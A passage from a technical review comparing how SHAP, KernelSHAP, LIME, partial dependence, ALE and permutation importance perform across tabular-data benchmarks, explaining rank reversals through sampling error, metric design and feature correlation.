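Shapley value sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the same quantity, so with the same reference value and enough samples they should give the same attributions and tie on every metric. In Sithakoul and colleagues' results, however, their scores were far apart. KernelSHAP came first on at most 12% of datasets. On the diamonds data, the faithfulness correlation for the neural network was 0.884 with Shapley value sampling, 0.773 with KernelSHAP and 0.728 with LIME. For boosted trees, the figures were 0.911, 0.870 and 0.837, respectively.

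The likely cause is estimation error. Nine features have only 2⁹ = 512 subsets, so exact Shapley values could have been computed for the diamonds data, and a gap between the two estimators suggests that at least one of them had not converged. Sithakoul and colleagues do not report how many samples each method used. Even with equal sample counts, the methods would have queried the model a different number of times. A sample in Shapley value sampling is one ordering of the features, which takes about as many queries as there are features, while a sample in KernelSHAP is one subset, which takes a single query. With 40 features and 25 samples each, Shapley value sampling would make about 1,000 queries and KernelSHAP would make 25.

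This affects how to read claims that "SHAP wins" or "SHAP loses". A study that used only KernelSHAP might have placed SHAP much closer to LIME on the same data. SHAP could also have looked less dominant if KernelSHAP had converged too. The two estimators would then have shared the first places, and the share for Shapley value sampling could have fallen from about 60% to about 30% without any change in its explanations.

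### LIME ahead on seven of eight datasets

Agarwal and colleagues found nearly the opposite on the eight datasets in their OpenXAI benchmark, seven of them real. They explained up to 1,000 test inputs per dataset and used 1,000 samples per explanation for LIME and 500 for KernelSHAP. The table gives the neural network scores on PGI, the metric based on small random changes to the top-ranked features, where higher is better.

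| Dataset | LIME | KernelSHAP | Random attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census income | 0.230 | 0.068 | 0.069 |
| Synthetic clusters | 0.117 | 0.092 | 0.053 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.101 | 0.053 | 0.026 |
| COMPAS | 0.090 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| Framingham heart study | 0.088 | 0.073 | 0.047 |
| Home equity credit | 0.081 | 0.044 | 0.042 |
| Pima diabetes | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.034 |
| German Credit | 0.056 | 0.063 | 0.030 |

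LIME scored higher on every dataset except German Credit, where the difference of 0.007 is little more than its standard error of about 0.006. On the census and home equity data, KernelSHAP did about as well as random attributions.

The other methods in the benchmark help explain why. On the census data, gradient times input, which reports contributions, scored 0.071, close to KernelSHAP, while the plain gradient, which reports slopes, scored 0.230, the same as LIME. Integrated gradients usually reports contributions, but Agarwal and colleagues switched off the step that multiplies by the feature's value, so it reported average slopes and scored 0.233. The methods that reported slopes therefore did better than those that reported contributions, as in Han and colleagues' noise tests. A feature at its reference value contributes nothing, even if a small increase would change the prediction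 a lot.

The same division appears when Agarwal and colleagues compare explanations of a logistic regression model with its coefficients, which are slopes. Across the eight datasets, LIME's rank correlation with the coefficients ranged from 0.88 to 0.995, and KernelSHAP's ranged from −0.05 to 0.87.

In each benchmark, one method led on most datasets. A different method led in each because Sithakoul and colleagues set features to zero and Agarwal and colleagues added noise, so neither benchmark refutes the other.

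One of the OpenXAI results changed between datasets even though the metric and settings stayed the same. Agarwal and colleagues measured how much an explanation changed when the input changed slightly, relative to the change in the network's internal representation. On their logarithmic scale, where lower scores mean steadier explanations, KernelSHAP scored 10.4 and LIME 15.1 on COMPAS, but KernelSHAP scored 12.0 and LIME 9.7 on the census data. The standard errors were below 0.1, so noise is unlikely to explain the reversal. KernelSHAP was steadier on four of the eight datasets and LIME on the other four, though the difference on German Credit was negligible.

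Still, this reversal may reflect the formula more than the quality of the explanations. The metric divides by the size of the explanation, so a few inputs where the network's slopes are nearly zero can dominate the average. On the Framingham heart data, LIME scored 26.5 and SmoothGrad, which also reports slopes, scored 25.9. Random attributions scored 11.3, which would make them far steadier than either.

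### KernelSHAP with 200 samples

Sithakoul and colleagues used standard model settings and did not separate correct predictions from wrong ones. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) tuned a logistic regression, a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each of 32 classification datasets. They then selected inputs that all three models classified correctly and inputs that all three got wrong, five per class where possible. They explained the models' predictions on these inputs with LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion, which they call feature ablation.

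They grouped the results into ten bands of model performance, separately for correct and wrong predictions, which gives 20 averages per method. The table shows the lowest and highest of these.

| Metric | LIME | KernelSHAP | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.12 to 0.45 | 0.89 to 1.46 | 0.02 to 0.64 |
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | −0.10 to 0.50 | 0.21 to 0.57 | 0.79 to 0.99 |
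| Selectivity (low is good) | 0.30 to 0.63 | 0.29 to 0.63 | 0.28 to 0.64 |

Average sensitivity measures how much an explanation typically changes over 20 small changes to the input. KernelSHAP was less steady than LIME in all 20 groups. Occlusion was steadier than LIME on this metric in half of the groups, although Pereira and colleagues call LIME the most robust of the three. But occlusion's largest single change score was 72.6, while LIME's never exceeded 2.1.

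Occlusion scores high on faithfulness because its attributions are computed in nearly the same way as the estimate they are tested against. The faithfulness estimate compares each feature's attribution with the change in the prediction when that feature is altered, and occlusion uses a similar change as the attribution. If both used the same replacement value and altered one feature at a time, the correlation would be exactly 1. Pereira and colleagues acknowledge that this similarity may raise occlusion's score. The comparison between LIME and KernelSHAP is more informative. LIME was the steadier of the two, but KernelSHAP was more faithful in 19 of the 20 groups.

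The three methods scored almost the same on selectivity, a deletion test. Their averages within a group never differed by more than 0.041, while the averages for different performance bands ranged from 0.28 to 0.64. Occlusion had the best average in nine of the ten bands of correct predictions, but by margins of 0.011 or less, so a table of win rates would make it look dominant when its advantage was tiny.

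KernelSHAP's instability conflicts with Kim's finding that SHAP's ranks were stable in every condition and LIME's were not. The instability may arise because Pereira and colleagues used only 200 samples per explanation. KernelSHAP estimates one coefficient per feature, and one of their datasets had 1,776 features. With 200 samples, infinitely many sets of 1,776 coefficients fit equally well, so the explanation depends on which feature subsets KernelSHAP sampled and how the software chooses among the solutions. Sampling again can therefore change the explanation for the same input.

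But no other dataset had more than 150 features, and the rest averaged fewer than 40, although giving each category its own column would have added more. With 40 columns, 200 samples are enough to give the regression a single solution. That solution can still be noisy when features interact, because 200 is a tiny fraction of the 2⁴⁰ possible subsets. With seven columns, there are only 128 subsets, so 200 samples could cover them all.

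The results fit this explanation. Complexity can't exceed the logarithm of the number of columns, and KernelSHAP's complexity was at least 2.9 in the three highest performance bands, so every dataset there had at least 19 columns. Its average sensitivity in those bands was at least 1.06. In the lower bands, which included some explanations with much lower complexity, sensitivity fell as low as 0.07. Sithakoul and colleagues' diamonds data also fit the explanation. They have nine features, and KernelSHAP was about as steady on them as LIME and Shapley value sampling.

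But LIME also had 200 samples, so the number of samples cannot be the whole cause. LIME's settings may have made it look steady. Pereira and colleagues fitted its coefficients with ridge regression, which pulls them towards zero, and set the width of its neighbourhood to 0.1. Under the weighting formula given earlier, an altered copy at a distance of 0.5 from the input would have a weight of about 10⁻¹¹. If most copies have almost no weight, ridge regression keeps the coefficients near zero, so they hardly change when the input does. This would also explain LIME's low faithfulness. Pereira and colleagues consider LIME unreliable with the settings they tested.

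The benchmark did not vary the number of samples, so attributing the instability to sampling noise remains an inference. Running KernelSHAP repeatedly on an unchanged input, as Patel did, would test it. If the explanations changed as much as they do under small input changes, sampling noise would be responsible. Until someone does this, the benchmark is good evidence about KernelSHAP with 200 samples but weak evidence about Shapley values.

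### Recovering the process behind the data

Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, used 81 simulated datasets to test whether explanations of a model can safely be treated as evidence about the world. They had reviewed 181 papers, mostly from business research, that used SHAP or LIME, and judged that 42.5% of them treated explanations this way. For example, a paper might explain a model that predicts which customers will leave, and then report what makes customers leave.

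They wrote a formula for each dataset, generated 5,000 cases from it, and trained several kinds of model to predict the outcome. The datasets covered every combination of 10, 20 or 30 features, three levels of correlation, and 0, 5 or 10 each of squared terms and interactions. They then explained the most accurate model and compared the explanation with the formula in two ways:

- **Direction:** when one feature changes slightly, does the explanation imply a change in the same direction as the true outcome? A score of 0.5 is about what guessing would give.
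- **Strength:** does the explainer rank the features of the trained model in the same order as it ranks the features of the true formula? The score is a rank correlation.

SHAP did better than LIME on average, and both averages were high. Wang and colleagues present the distributions as curves without a table of averages, so the size of SHAP's lead is hard to state. Both methods did badly on some datasets. In the worst cases, SHAP's strength score and LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5.

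The strength scores do not show whether SHAP or LIME gives the more correct ranking, because they compare each method only with itself. Each score measures how similar a method's results are for the trained model and the true formula. A method could therefore score high even if its rankings of both were misleading.

More importantly, neither score measures faithfulness to the model, because an explanation that correctly describes a model's mistake loses points for it. When Wang and colleagues trained models of varying accuracy on the same data, SHAP's direction score rose by about 0.10 with each five-point rise in accuracy, even though the explainer stayed the same.

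No explainer could have succeeded reliably on 27 of the 81 datasets. Every dataset has one feature built to correlate with another, and in these 27, which have the highest of the three correlation levels, it is an exact copy. A model can divide the effects between the two copies in any way without losing accuracy, much as the earlier models f = x₁ and g could not be told apart using real data.

Wang and colleagues also compared the ten best models for each dataset, whose accuracies were within three percentage points of one another. In one dataset, SHAP ranked the same feature first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another. Across datasets, the more closely the ten models' rankings agreed, the closer they were to the truth, with a correlation of 0.79 for SHAP and 0.70 for LIME. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore train several good models and treat disagreement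 among their explanations as a warning.

### Real reversals and near-ties

*AGOP-IxG* (Katakam, 2026) reports both a clear change in how the methods rank and a near-tie. The paper proposes a gradient-based method of the same name, which multiplies each feature's distance from its mean by a gradient filtered to keep the directions that matter most across the training data. Katakam compared it with LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input, first on synthetic data with 20 features, where the relevant ones were known, and then on real data.

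Like Wang and colleagues, Katakam compared explanations with the formula behind the data, but left out inputs that the model misclassified. When the outcome depended on straight-line effects, LIME did best of the five methods, with 91.5% of its top-ranked features among the truly most important ones, compared with 80.1% for SHAP. LIME came last when the outcome depended on curved effects (42.3%, compared with 51.5% for SHAP) or interactions (36.7%, compared with 47.8%). The first gap between LIME and SHAP was about twice the standard deviation over four seeds, and the other two were at least six times their standard deviations. LIME's change of rank is to be expected, because it fits straight lines.

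On real data, Katakam used a remove-and-retrain test with two datasets, Adult census income and credit card defaults. For each method, Katakam ranked the features by average attribution, replaced the top 5% to 50% with their means, and trained a new network each time. The score is the area under the curve of accuracy against the share of features removed, and a lower score is better.

| Method | Adult | Credit card defaults |
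|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | **0.3940** ± 0.0011 | 0.3813 ± 0.0039 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 ± 0.0009 | 0.3834 ± 0.0014 |
| LIME | 0.3951 ± 0.0020 | **0.3743** ± 0.0030 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 ± 0.0023 | 0.3755 ± 0.0025 |
| AGOP-IxG | 0.4005 ± 0.0016 | 0.3787 ± 0.0012 |

A different method ranks first on each dataset, and the top two methods on Adult are the bottom two on the credit data, but this is weak evidence that the best method depends on the dataset. Integrated gradients led LIME on Adult by only 0.0011, no more than the standard deviation of either score. LIME led SHAP by 0.0023 on Adult and 0.0012 on the credit data, and neither lead is clearly larger than the variation between seeds.

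One pair of methods did switch order between datasets by more than the noise. Gradient times input beat AGOP-IxG by 0.0063 on Adult and lost to it by 0.0047 on the credit data, and both gaps were more than three times the larger standard deviation. Both are still small in practice, at about 1.3 and 0.9 percentage points of average accuracy (the area under the curve divided by 0.5, because the curve covers removals from 0 to 50%).

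Katakam concludes that all five methods identify comparably important features, but their similar scores could also mean that the test is insensitive. On Adult, the network's accuracy was 81.5% with all features and averaged about 79% over the removals, which left little room for differences between rankings. The drop may have been small because the retrained networks could use duplicate information in the remaining features. The test also compared the five methods only with one another. Including a random ranking would have shown how much accuracy falls when features are removed regardless of their importance.

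## When does partial dependence do better than SHAP?

The benchmarks in the last section leave out partial dependence because it produces curves rather than attributions. Reducing each curve to one importance score would allow a comparison but discard the curve's shape. For example, two curves with the same score can slope in opposite directions.

The metric that Selbæk and Hammer tested on damaged explanations avoids this problem. It turns every explanation into curves and scores how well the sum of those curves reproduces the model's predictions.

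### Turning four explanations into curves

Let cⱼ be the curve for feature j, shifted so that its average over the training data is zero. The prediction rebuilt from an explanation is

g(x) = average prediction + c₁(x₁) + c₂(x₂) + … + c_p(x_p),

and its score is the share of the model's variation that it reproduces on data held out from the explanation,

R² = 1 − (mean squared difference between f and g) / (variance of f).

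Partial dependence and ALE already produce curves. Selbæk and Hammer computed partial dependence at 25 values of each feature, averaging over 300 rows, and computed ALE over 20 intervals.

For each feature, they split many training rows into 20 bins of about equal size, averaged the feature's SHAP values within each bin, and joined the averages with straight lines.

LIME's coefficients are slopes, so the researchers first multiplied each one by the feature's distance from its mean. If the slope for income is 0.02 per thousand dollars and an applicant earns $10,000 more than average, income contributes 0.2. They then binned these contributions the same way as the SHAP values.

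The averaging loses SHAP's guarantee that the values for each case add up to its prediction. In the first section's example, f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, the SHAP values at (1,1) are 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to the gap between the prediction of 6 and the average prediction of 2. When x₁ is 1, its SHAP value is 2.5 if x₂ is 1 and 1.5 if x₂ is 0, so the height of its curve is the average of the two, 2. The curve for x₂ has a height of 1 at x₂ = 1. Adding both heights to the average prediction gives 2 + 2 + 1 = 5, which is 1 less than the model's prediction.

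Selbæk and Hammer reject the alternative of skipping the curves and predicting each new input from the SHAP totals of nearby training rows. A row's SHAP values always sum to its prediction minus the average, so invented attributions with the same totals would get the same score. The approach does make sense for LIME, whose local models can make predictions at nearby points, but it scored 0.463, lower than LIME's curves.

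### The best possible sum of separate effects

Selbæk and Hammer prove that when the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best additive summary of a model. An additive summary is any constant plus one function of each feature, and "best" means having the smallest mean squared error. The result follows from a known way of splitting functions into main effects and interactions. In outline, the proof goes as follows:

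1. If the features are independent, fixing one of them does not affect the distribution of the others. The partial dependence curve at t therefore equals the average prediction among inputs where the feature equals t.
2. Let r be the error left after adding up the curves. Among inputs that share a value of feature j, the curve for j already accounts for the average prediction, and the other curves average zero. So r averages zero at every value of every feature.
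3. Changing the summary means adding some other sum of one-feature functions, a. Because r averages zero at every value of each feature, r and a are uncorrelated.
4. The new mean squared error is therefore the average of r² plus the average of a², which cannot be less than the average of r² alone.

For f = 2x₁ + 4x₁x₂, the partial dependence curves also give 5 at (1,1), which is 1 less than the true value because they leave out the interaction between the features. At the four inputs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1), the errors are 1, −1, −1 and 1, which average zero when either feature is held fixed. The mean squared error is 1 and the variance of f is 6, so R² is 5/6, or about 0.83, which is the highest any pair of curves could achieve.

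A low score can therefore mean that the model has strong interactions, rather than that the explanation is poor. Plotting two features jointly can recover some of what single-feature curves miss. Szepannek (2019), in *How Much Can We See?*, used a similar R² score to measure how closely partial dependence reproduces a model. For a random forest that predicts Boston house prices, the best single-feature curve scored 0.512, while a joint surface for the number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents scored 0.759.

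The proof fails when features depend on one another. Knowing one feature then changes the likely values of the others, so step 1 no longer holds and other curves can fit better than partial dependence. On their real data, Selbæk and Hammer found that 48% of the scores for the other three methods were above the supposed ceiling set by partial dependence. Asashiba, Kozuma and Iwasawa (2025), in *midr*, describe a way to find the ceiling without assuming independence, by fitting the best sum of one-feature functions directly to the model's predictions. Such a fit would show how much each explanation method loses and how much of that loss is unavoidable for any set of separate curves.

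### Scores on 13 real datasets

The comparison used nine synthetic designs and the same 13 real datasets as the damage test, which had 270 to 8,192 rows and 5 to 57 columns after encoding. The models were random forests, boosted trees, neural networks and support vector machines, which draw smooth boundaries based on distances between examples. Each random split held out a quarter of the rows.

They also tried rescaling the curves by multiplying each feature's curve by a constant, chosen by least squares to match the model's predictions on the training data. Rescaling can correct a curve that is too flat or too steep, but a completely flat curve stays flat.

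| Source of the curves | R² without rescaling | R² with rescaling | AUC for the true outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.798 | 0.823 | 0.895 |
| ALE | 0.713 | 0.806 | 0.870 |
| Partial dependence | 0.702 | 0.805 | 0.890 |
| LIME | 0.540 | 0.762 | 0.845 |

Without rescaling, SHAP beat partial dependence on 12 of the 13 datasets, by 0.096 on average (p = 0.019 after correcting for multiple comparisons). The gap of 0.011 between ALE and partial dependence could easily be due to chance (p = 0.78).

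Rescaling the curves cuts SHAP's lead over partial dependence from 0.096 to 0.018, so the partial dependence curves mostly had useful shapes but the wrong heights. LIME's score rises even more, from 0.540 to 0.762, because its shrunken coefficients make its curves too flat. Someone reading the charts by eye would not rescale the curves, so the scores without rescaling are closer to ordinary use. But a reader who only wants to know where an effect rises or falls would lose little by using partial dependence.

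The last column shows the AUC of the rebuilt predictions against the true outcome, without rescaling. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher prediction than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so stretching them all by the same factor would not change it. SHAP leads partial dependence by only 0.005, and ALE falls behind both. The original models averaged 0.917, an additive model fitted directly to the outcomes scored 0.900, and a linear model scored 0.883. Selbæk and Hammer conclude that the four explanation methods differ little on this measure.

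Selbæk and Hammer left out datasets in which more than 60% of the columns had only two values, such as German Credit, because a curve with only two points is always a straight line. Their results are therefore weak evidence about tables made up mostly of yes-or-no answers. They also removed the magic_telescope dataset, because partial dependence did so badly on one support vector machine that this single result dominated the averages. Keeping it would probably have increased SHAP's average lead.

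### Why the SHAP and partial dependence curves differ

The order reversed on all five synthetic designs with independent features, where SHAP scored lower than partial dependence, though by only 0.005 on average. Selbæk and Hammer think this confirms their theorem and conclude that feature dependence alone determines the ranking.

A formula in Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees*, helps explain the result. It builds on *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022), which splits a model into main effects and interactions. For two features, let m₁ be the partial dependence curve of x₁ minus the average prediction. Let m₁₂ be the part of the prediction left over after subtracting the average and both main effects. Then, with marginal filling,

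SHAP value of x₁ = m₁(x₁) + ½ m₁₂(x₁, x₂).

In the example at (1,1), m₁ is 2 and m₁₂ is 1, so the SHAP value is 2.5. With more features, SHAP adds half of every two-way interaction that involves the feature, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on.

A SHAP curve averages SHAP values over inputs that share a value of x₁. The main effect m₁ is the same for all those inputs, so the curve can differ from the partial dependence curve only through the average of the interaction terms. That average is zero if the features are independent or the model has no interactions. With enough data, the two curves therefore differ only if the model has interactions and the features depend on one another.

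SHAP trails partial dependence by 0.005 on independent features because of how the two methods estimate the curve. Partial dependence computes it directly, while the SHAP version bins a limited number of explained rows, which adds error. Partial dependence is also simpler to compute, because it needs one curve per feature rather than an average for every subset of features.

The earlier model f = x₁x₂, whose features are standard normal with correlation ρ, shows what happens when both conditions hold. Its partial dependence curves are flat. The SHAP curve for x₁ is ½ρ(x₁² − 1), because x₂ tends to be large and positive when x₁ is, and large and negative when x₁ is. The ALE curve is the same. (Apley prints the ALE formula without the ½, but integrating the average slope, ρx₁, produces it.) Adding up the curves gives these values of R²:

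| Correlation ρ | Partial dependence | SHAP or ALE | Best possible sum of curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

By the theorem, partial dependence is optimal when the features are independent, but even the best sum of curves then reproduces none of the variation in this model's predictions. At a correlation of 0.9, the SHAP curves reproduce the predictions almost perfectly, while the partial dependence curves still reproduce none of the variation.

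Whether that makes SHAP the better explanation depends on the question. The flat partial dependence curve correctly shows that changing x₁ without regard to x₂ has no effect on average. The SHAP curve shows how x₁'s contribution tends to vary across real inputs, where x₂ usually moves with x₁. Selbæk and Hammer score the curves on real rows of data, so curves that reflect how features occur together score better. Someone who wants to know the average effect of changing one input alone could reasonably prefer the partial dependence curve despite its lower score.

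### Does feature dependence decide the ranking?

Selbæk and Hammer report a contrast between synthetic data with independent features and real data with dependent ones, but the two groups also differ in other ways. All the synthetic designs had 2,000 rows, eight normally distributed features and the same underlying formula, while the real datasets varied in size, number of features and the shape of their distributions. The types of interaction could also differ. The contrast is consistent with dependence determining the ranking, but it cannot show that dependence alone did so.

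The same study allowed a better test of whether dependence between features decides the ranking. Three of its nine synthetic designs used the same formula and gave the same share to interactions, but the correlation between every pair of features was 0.3 in one, 0.6 in another and 0.85 in the third. If dependence does decide the ranking, SHAP's lead over partial dependence should grow with the correlation. Selbæk and Hammer do not report how the two methods compared on these designs.

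They report how much rescaling improves partial dependence. The theorem implies that rescaling cannot help when the features are independent, because the original curves are already the best. They therefore propose using the improvement to test for dependence without estimating the features' joint distribution. The table shows the improvement as a percentage of the R² without rescaling.

| Correlation | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
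|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (range over five designs) | −0.1 to 0.3 | −4.1 to −1.5 | −0.3 to 0.3 | −0.4 to 0.1 |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 18.0 | 7.2 |
| 0.85 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 59.0 | 38.0 |

The correlation was the main thing that changed between the last three rows, so this is good evidence that it distorts partial dependence curves. The size of the distortion also depends on the model. At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled curves had an R² of about 0.9 for the two tree models but only 0.54 for the neural network and 0.62 for the support vector machine. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that the distortion is smaller for trees because their predictions at unrealistic inputs stay within the range of values they learned from real ones, whereas the smooth models can extrapolate to extreme values. They did not test this explanation.

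The gain from rescaling can be misleading as a test for dependence. Noise or shrinkage can produce a gain without any dependence, as LIME's large improvement shows. The gain can also be zero when dependence is strong. In the x₁x₂ example with a correlation of 0.9, rescaling a flat curve leaves it flat, so there is no gain, even though other curves could have raised R² from 0 to 0.99.

Selbæk and Hammer estimate that leaving the curves unscaled lowers R² by only 1% to 2% at the correlations typical of tabular data, but on their real data, rescaling raised partial dependence's score from 0.702 to 0.805, a gain of about 15%. Either the real datasets had stronger dependence than the design with a correlation of 0.3, or something else also gave the curves the wrong heights.

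### Was the smoothing responsible?

SHAP's lead could have come from the binning step, which partial dependence does not use. Averaging within bins reflects how features occur together, so it might help whatever numbers are averaged. To check this, Selbæk and Hammer binned the model's own predictions in the same way, without any explanation method, which gives the average prediction at each value of a feature. If binning alone explained SHAP's lead, these curves should have done as well as SHAP's.

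With rescaling, the binned predictions did worse, averaging an R² of 0.781, compared with 0.805 for partial dependence, 0.806 for ALE and 0.823 for SHAP. The differences from partial dependence and SHAP were statistically significant, but the difference from ALE was not (p = 0.08). SHAP scored almost the same with both versions of TreeSHAP tested.

Selbæk and Hammer conclude that SHAP's advantage comes from its attributions rather than the binning. Their control supports only the narrower conclusion that binning the predictions alone is not enough. According to Liu and colleagues' formula, a SHAP curve differs from a partial dependence curve only because some of the interaction remains after averaging over inputs with the same feature value. Binning does that averaging, so SHAP's advantage depends on both the attributions and the binning.

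The control also covers only rescaled curves, for which SHAP's lead over partial dependence was just 0.018. Selbæk and Hammer had a good reason to limit it this way, because if several features carry the same information, each binned curve contains the whole shared effect, and adding the curves without rescaling would count that effect several times. But this leaves the larger lead of 0.096 without a control.

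### Partial dependence or ALE

ALE did no better than partial dependence on real data, which is surprising because it was designed for dependent features. Selbæk and Hammer suggest that ALE benefits from avoiding unrealistic inputs, but that its curves are hard to interpret when features interact. They did not test this explanation. Another possible reason is that ALE needs more data.

Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, measured both problems in simulations where they knew the true curves. In one simulation, the outcome was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ plus noise, with a correlation of 0.9 between x₁ and x₂. They fitted tuned boosted trees to 1,250 rows, estimated the curves from the same rows, and repeated this 30 times. For x₁, the mean squared error was 0.281 for partial dependence and 0.016 for ALE. The true partial dependence curve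 is a straight line with a variance of 1, so the partial dependence error was more than a quarter of that variance.

More data did not solve the problem. With 10,000 rows, a fifth of them held out to estimate the curves, the error for partial dependence was still 0.180, compared with 0.005 for ALE. When Heiß and colleagues instead used a smooth additive model with interaction terms, the error for partial dependence was only 0.005, even with 1,250 rows. That type of model could closely represent the true formula, so its predictions remained accurate even at combinations of x₁ and x₂ that rarely occurred.

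Selbæk and Hammer found that partial dependence worked better for trees than for smooth models, but they compared the curves with the trained model's predictions, while Heiß and colleagues compared them with the true process behind the data. Both findings can hold, because a tree's partial dependence curves can add up to roughly what the tree predicts and still misrepresent a feature's true effect.

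The two methods' errors are also measured against different true curves. In this simulation, the true partial dependence curve for x₁ is the line x₁, and the true ALE curve is x₁ + 0.45x₁², apart from a constant. ALE estimated its curve far more accurately than partial dependence estimated its own, but this does not show that the ALE curve is the right one for the user's question.

ALE's weakness is that it divides the data into intervals and estimates the effect in each from few rows. A partial dependence curve averages over all n rows at every point, while an ALE curve with K intervals averages over about n/K rows in each. With 250 rows and 100 intervals, that is two or three rows per interval. In the correlated simulation, Heiß and colleagues also trained on 1,000 rows and estimated the curves from the other 250. ALE's error rose from 0.016 to 0.047, while partial dependence's rose from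 0.281 to 0.301.

When the features were independent, ALE offered little advantage over partial dependence, and its noise mattered more. Heiß and colleagues tested this with a standard formula in which x₁ and x₂ interact but all features are independent. With 1,250 rows and well-tuned boosted trees, the variance of the curve for x₁ was 0.034 for ALE and 0.022 for partial dependence. When the trees overfitted, it was 1.02 for ALE and 0.09 for partial dependence. An overfitted model's predictions jump erratically between nearby feature values, and ALE adds up those jumps.

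With enough data, the choice between partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) may make little visible difference. Apley compared the two methods on census records of 30,162 people, using boosted trees to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Their curves for age, education and working hours were nearly identical, but each partial dependence curve took about nine minutes to compute and each ALE curve about nine seconds.

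An analyst can run partial dependence and accumulated local effects (ALE) on the same model to check whether the choice between them matters. *Model Interpretation* (2018) proposes drawing both curves on one chart, together with the average prediction at each value of the feature. If the two curves agree but the average prediction differs, the features are correlated but the effect of this one is mostly additive, so partial dependence is probably safe. If the two curves are far apart, the feature interacts with features it is correlated with, partial dependence is relying on unrealistic inputs, or both. Plotting a separate curve for each row, before averaging, can help show whether unrealistic inputs are the cause.

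## Which properties of the data and the model change the ranking?

Dependence between features affects whether partial dependence or SHAP reproduces a model better, and it also affects permutation importance. The number of features, noise, encoding and the type of model might also change how the methods compare. Most benchmarks change all these properties at once from one dataset to the next, so the most useful evidence comes from experiments that change one property and keep the others fixed.

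### Correlation and permutation importance

Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, tested permutation importance on simulated data with ten features between 0 and 1. (Zhou joined them as an author for the 2021 published version.) The outcome was

y = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ + 0x₆ + 0.5x₇ + 0.8x₈ + 1.2x₉ + 1.5x₁₀ + a little noise.

Hooker and Mentch trained random forests, neural networks and linear regressions on 2,000 rows and averaged the results over many simulations. The correlation between x₁ and x₂ was 0 in one version of the data and 0.9 in another, and all other features were independent.

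With independent features, permutation importance ranked the features by their coefficients for all three models. At a correlation of 0.9, it ranked x₁ and x₂ above x₃, x₄ and x₅ for the forests and networks, although all five have the same coefficient. It often ranked them above x₉ too, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking for linear regression did not change. Hooker and Mentch prove that shuffling a feature in a linear model raises the mean squared error by 2β² times the feature's variance on average, where β is its coefficient. This increase does not depend on the correlation between features, so correlation distorts the ranking only when the model is flexible.

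They explain the problem with a simpler simulation, in which the outcome is x₁ plus noise, and x₂ has no effect but has a 0.9 correlation with x₁. Almost all the data lie near the diagonal where the two features are equal. Shuffling x₂ can move a row from the corner where both features are high to an empty corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low. Trees have no data there, so some extend the neighbouring region where both features are high, and others extend the one where both are low. If half the trees predict about 1 and half about 0, the forest predicts 0.5, although the correct value is still near 1. Permutation importance counts this error as importance for x₂. Neural networks instead gave widely varying predictions in the empty corners, which also inflated the error.

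With small samples, even weak correlation inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂. Larger samples removed the inflation when the correlation was weak but only reduced it when the correlation was strong, even with 5,000 rows.

Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing the shuffled feature from values consistent with the other features or retraining the model without the feature's information. Both remedies make correlated features less important, not more. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, calculated the size of this effect for the same ten-feature formula. When the correlation rises from 0 to 0.9, the conditional importance of x₁ falls from 0.167 to 0.033. That puts it below x₇, at 0.044, although x₇ has half the coefficient. (The figures are approximate, because the importance of the unrelated features also rose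 by about 5% when it should have stayed the same.)

Both values are meaningful, although Borgonovo and colleagues treat the conditional one as the correct answer. The 0.167 measures how much the formula depends on x₁, while the 0.033 measures how much information x₁ has that the other features lack. Only the inflated values from forests and networks measure neither.

The inflation also varies between flexible models. When Borgonovo and colleagues repeated the experiment, ordinary shuffling inflated the importance of x₁ and x₂ for random forests, but for neural networks their importance stayed close to the value for independent features. The networks explained about 99% of the variation in new data, compared with 85% for the forests, so they may have learned the straight-line formula well enough to extrapolate correctly.

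Retraining the model can also change the ranking on real data. Hooker and Mentch trained a random forest to predict hourly bike rentals and found that temperature looked important under ordinary permutation but quite unimportant when they retrained the forest with temperature shuffled. Someone using the ordinary permutation ranking to select features might have kept temperature and dropped the year.

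### Correlation and SHAP

Correlation affects SHAP in two ways. First, training can divide an effect among correlated features in many ways, as with the earlier models f = x₁ and g, and marginal SHAP reflects whichever division the model learned. A regression that penalises large squared weights would divide the effect equally between exact copies of a feature, so an even split in the SHAP values would come from the training method, not from SHAP.

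The second is that SHAP evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs when it fills in missing features. Borgonovo and colleagues show this with the Boston Housing data, which has 506 records and 13 features. They fitted a linear regression with all pairwise interactions, which explained about 92% of the variation in the test data. For one house valued at 8.8 thousand dollars, the model predicted 6.0, but SHAP gave the property tax rate an attribution of 448. Attributions must sum to the prediction minus the average, which was about 22.5, so the other features had to total about −465. One of the predictions used in the calculation was around −1,000.

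Permutation importance did just as badly on this regression. Shuffling the share of land zoned for large plots raised the squared error by about 220, while always predicting the average price would give an error of only about 84. Restricting the shuffled values to realistic ones cut the importance to 0.72 with one of the researchers' methods and to 54 with another, so the correction depends heavily on the method.

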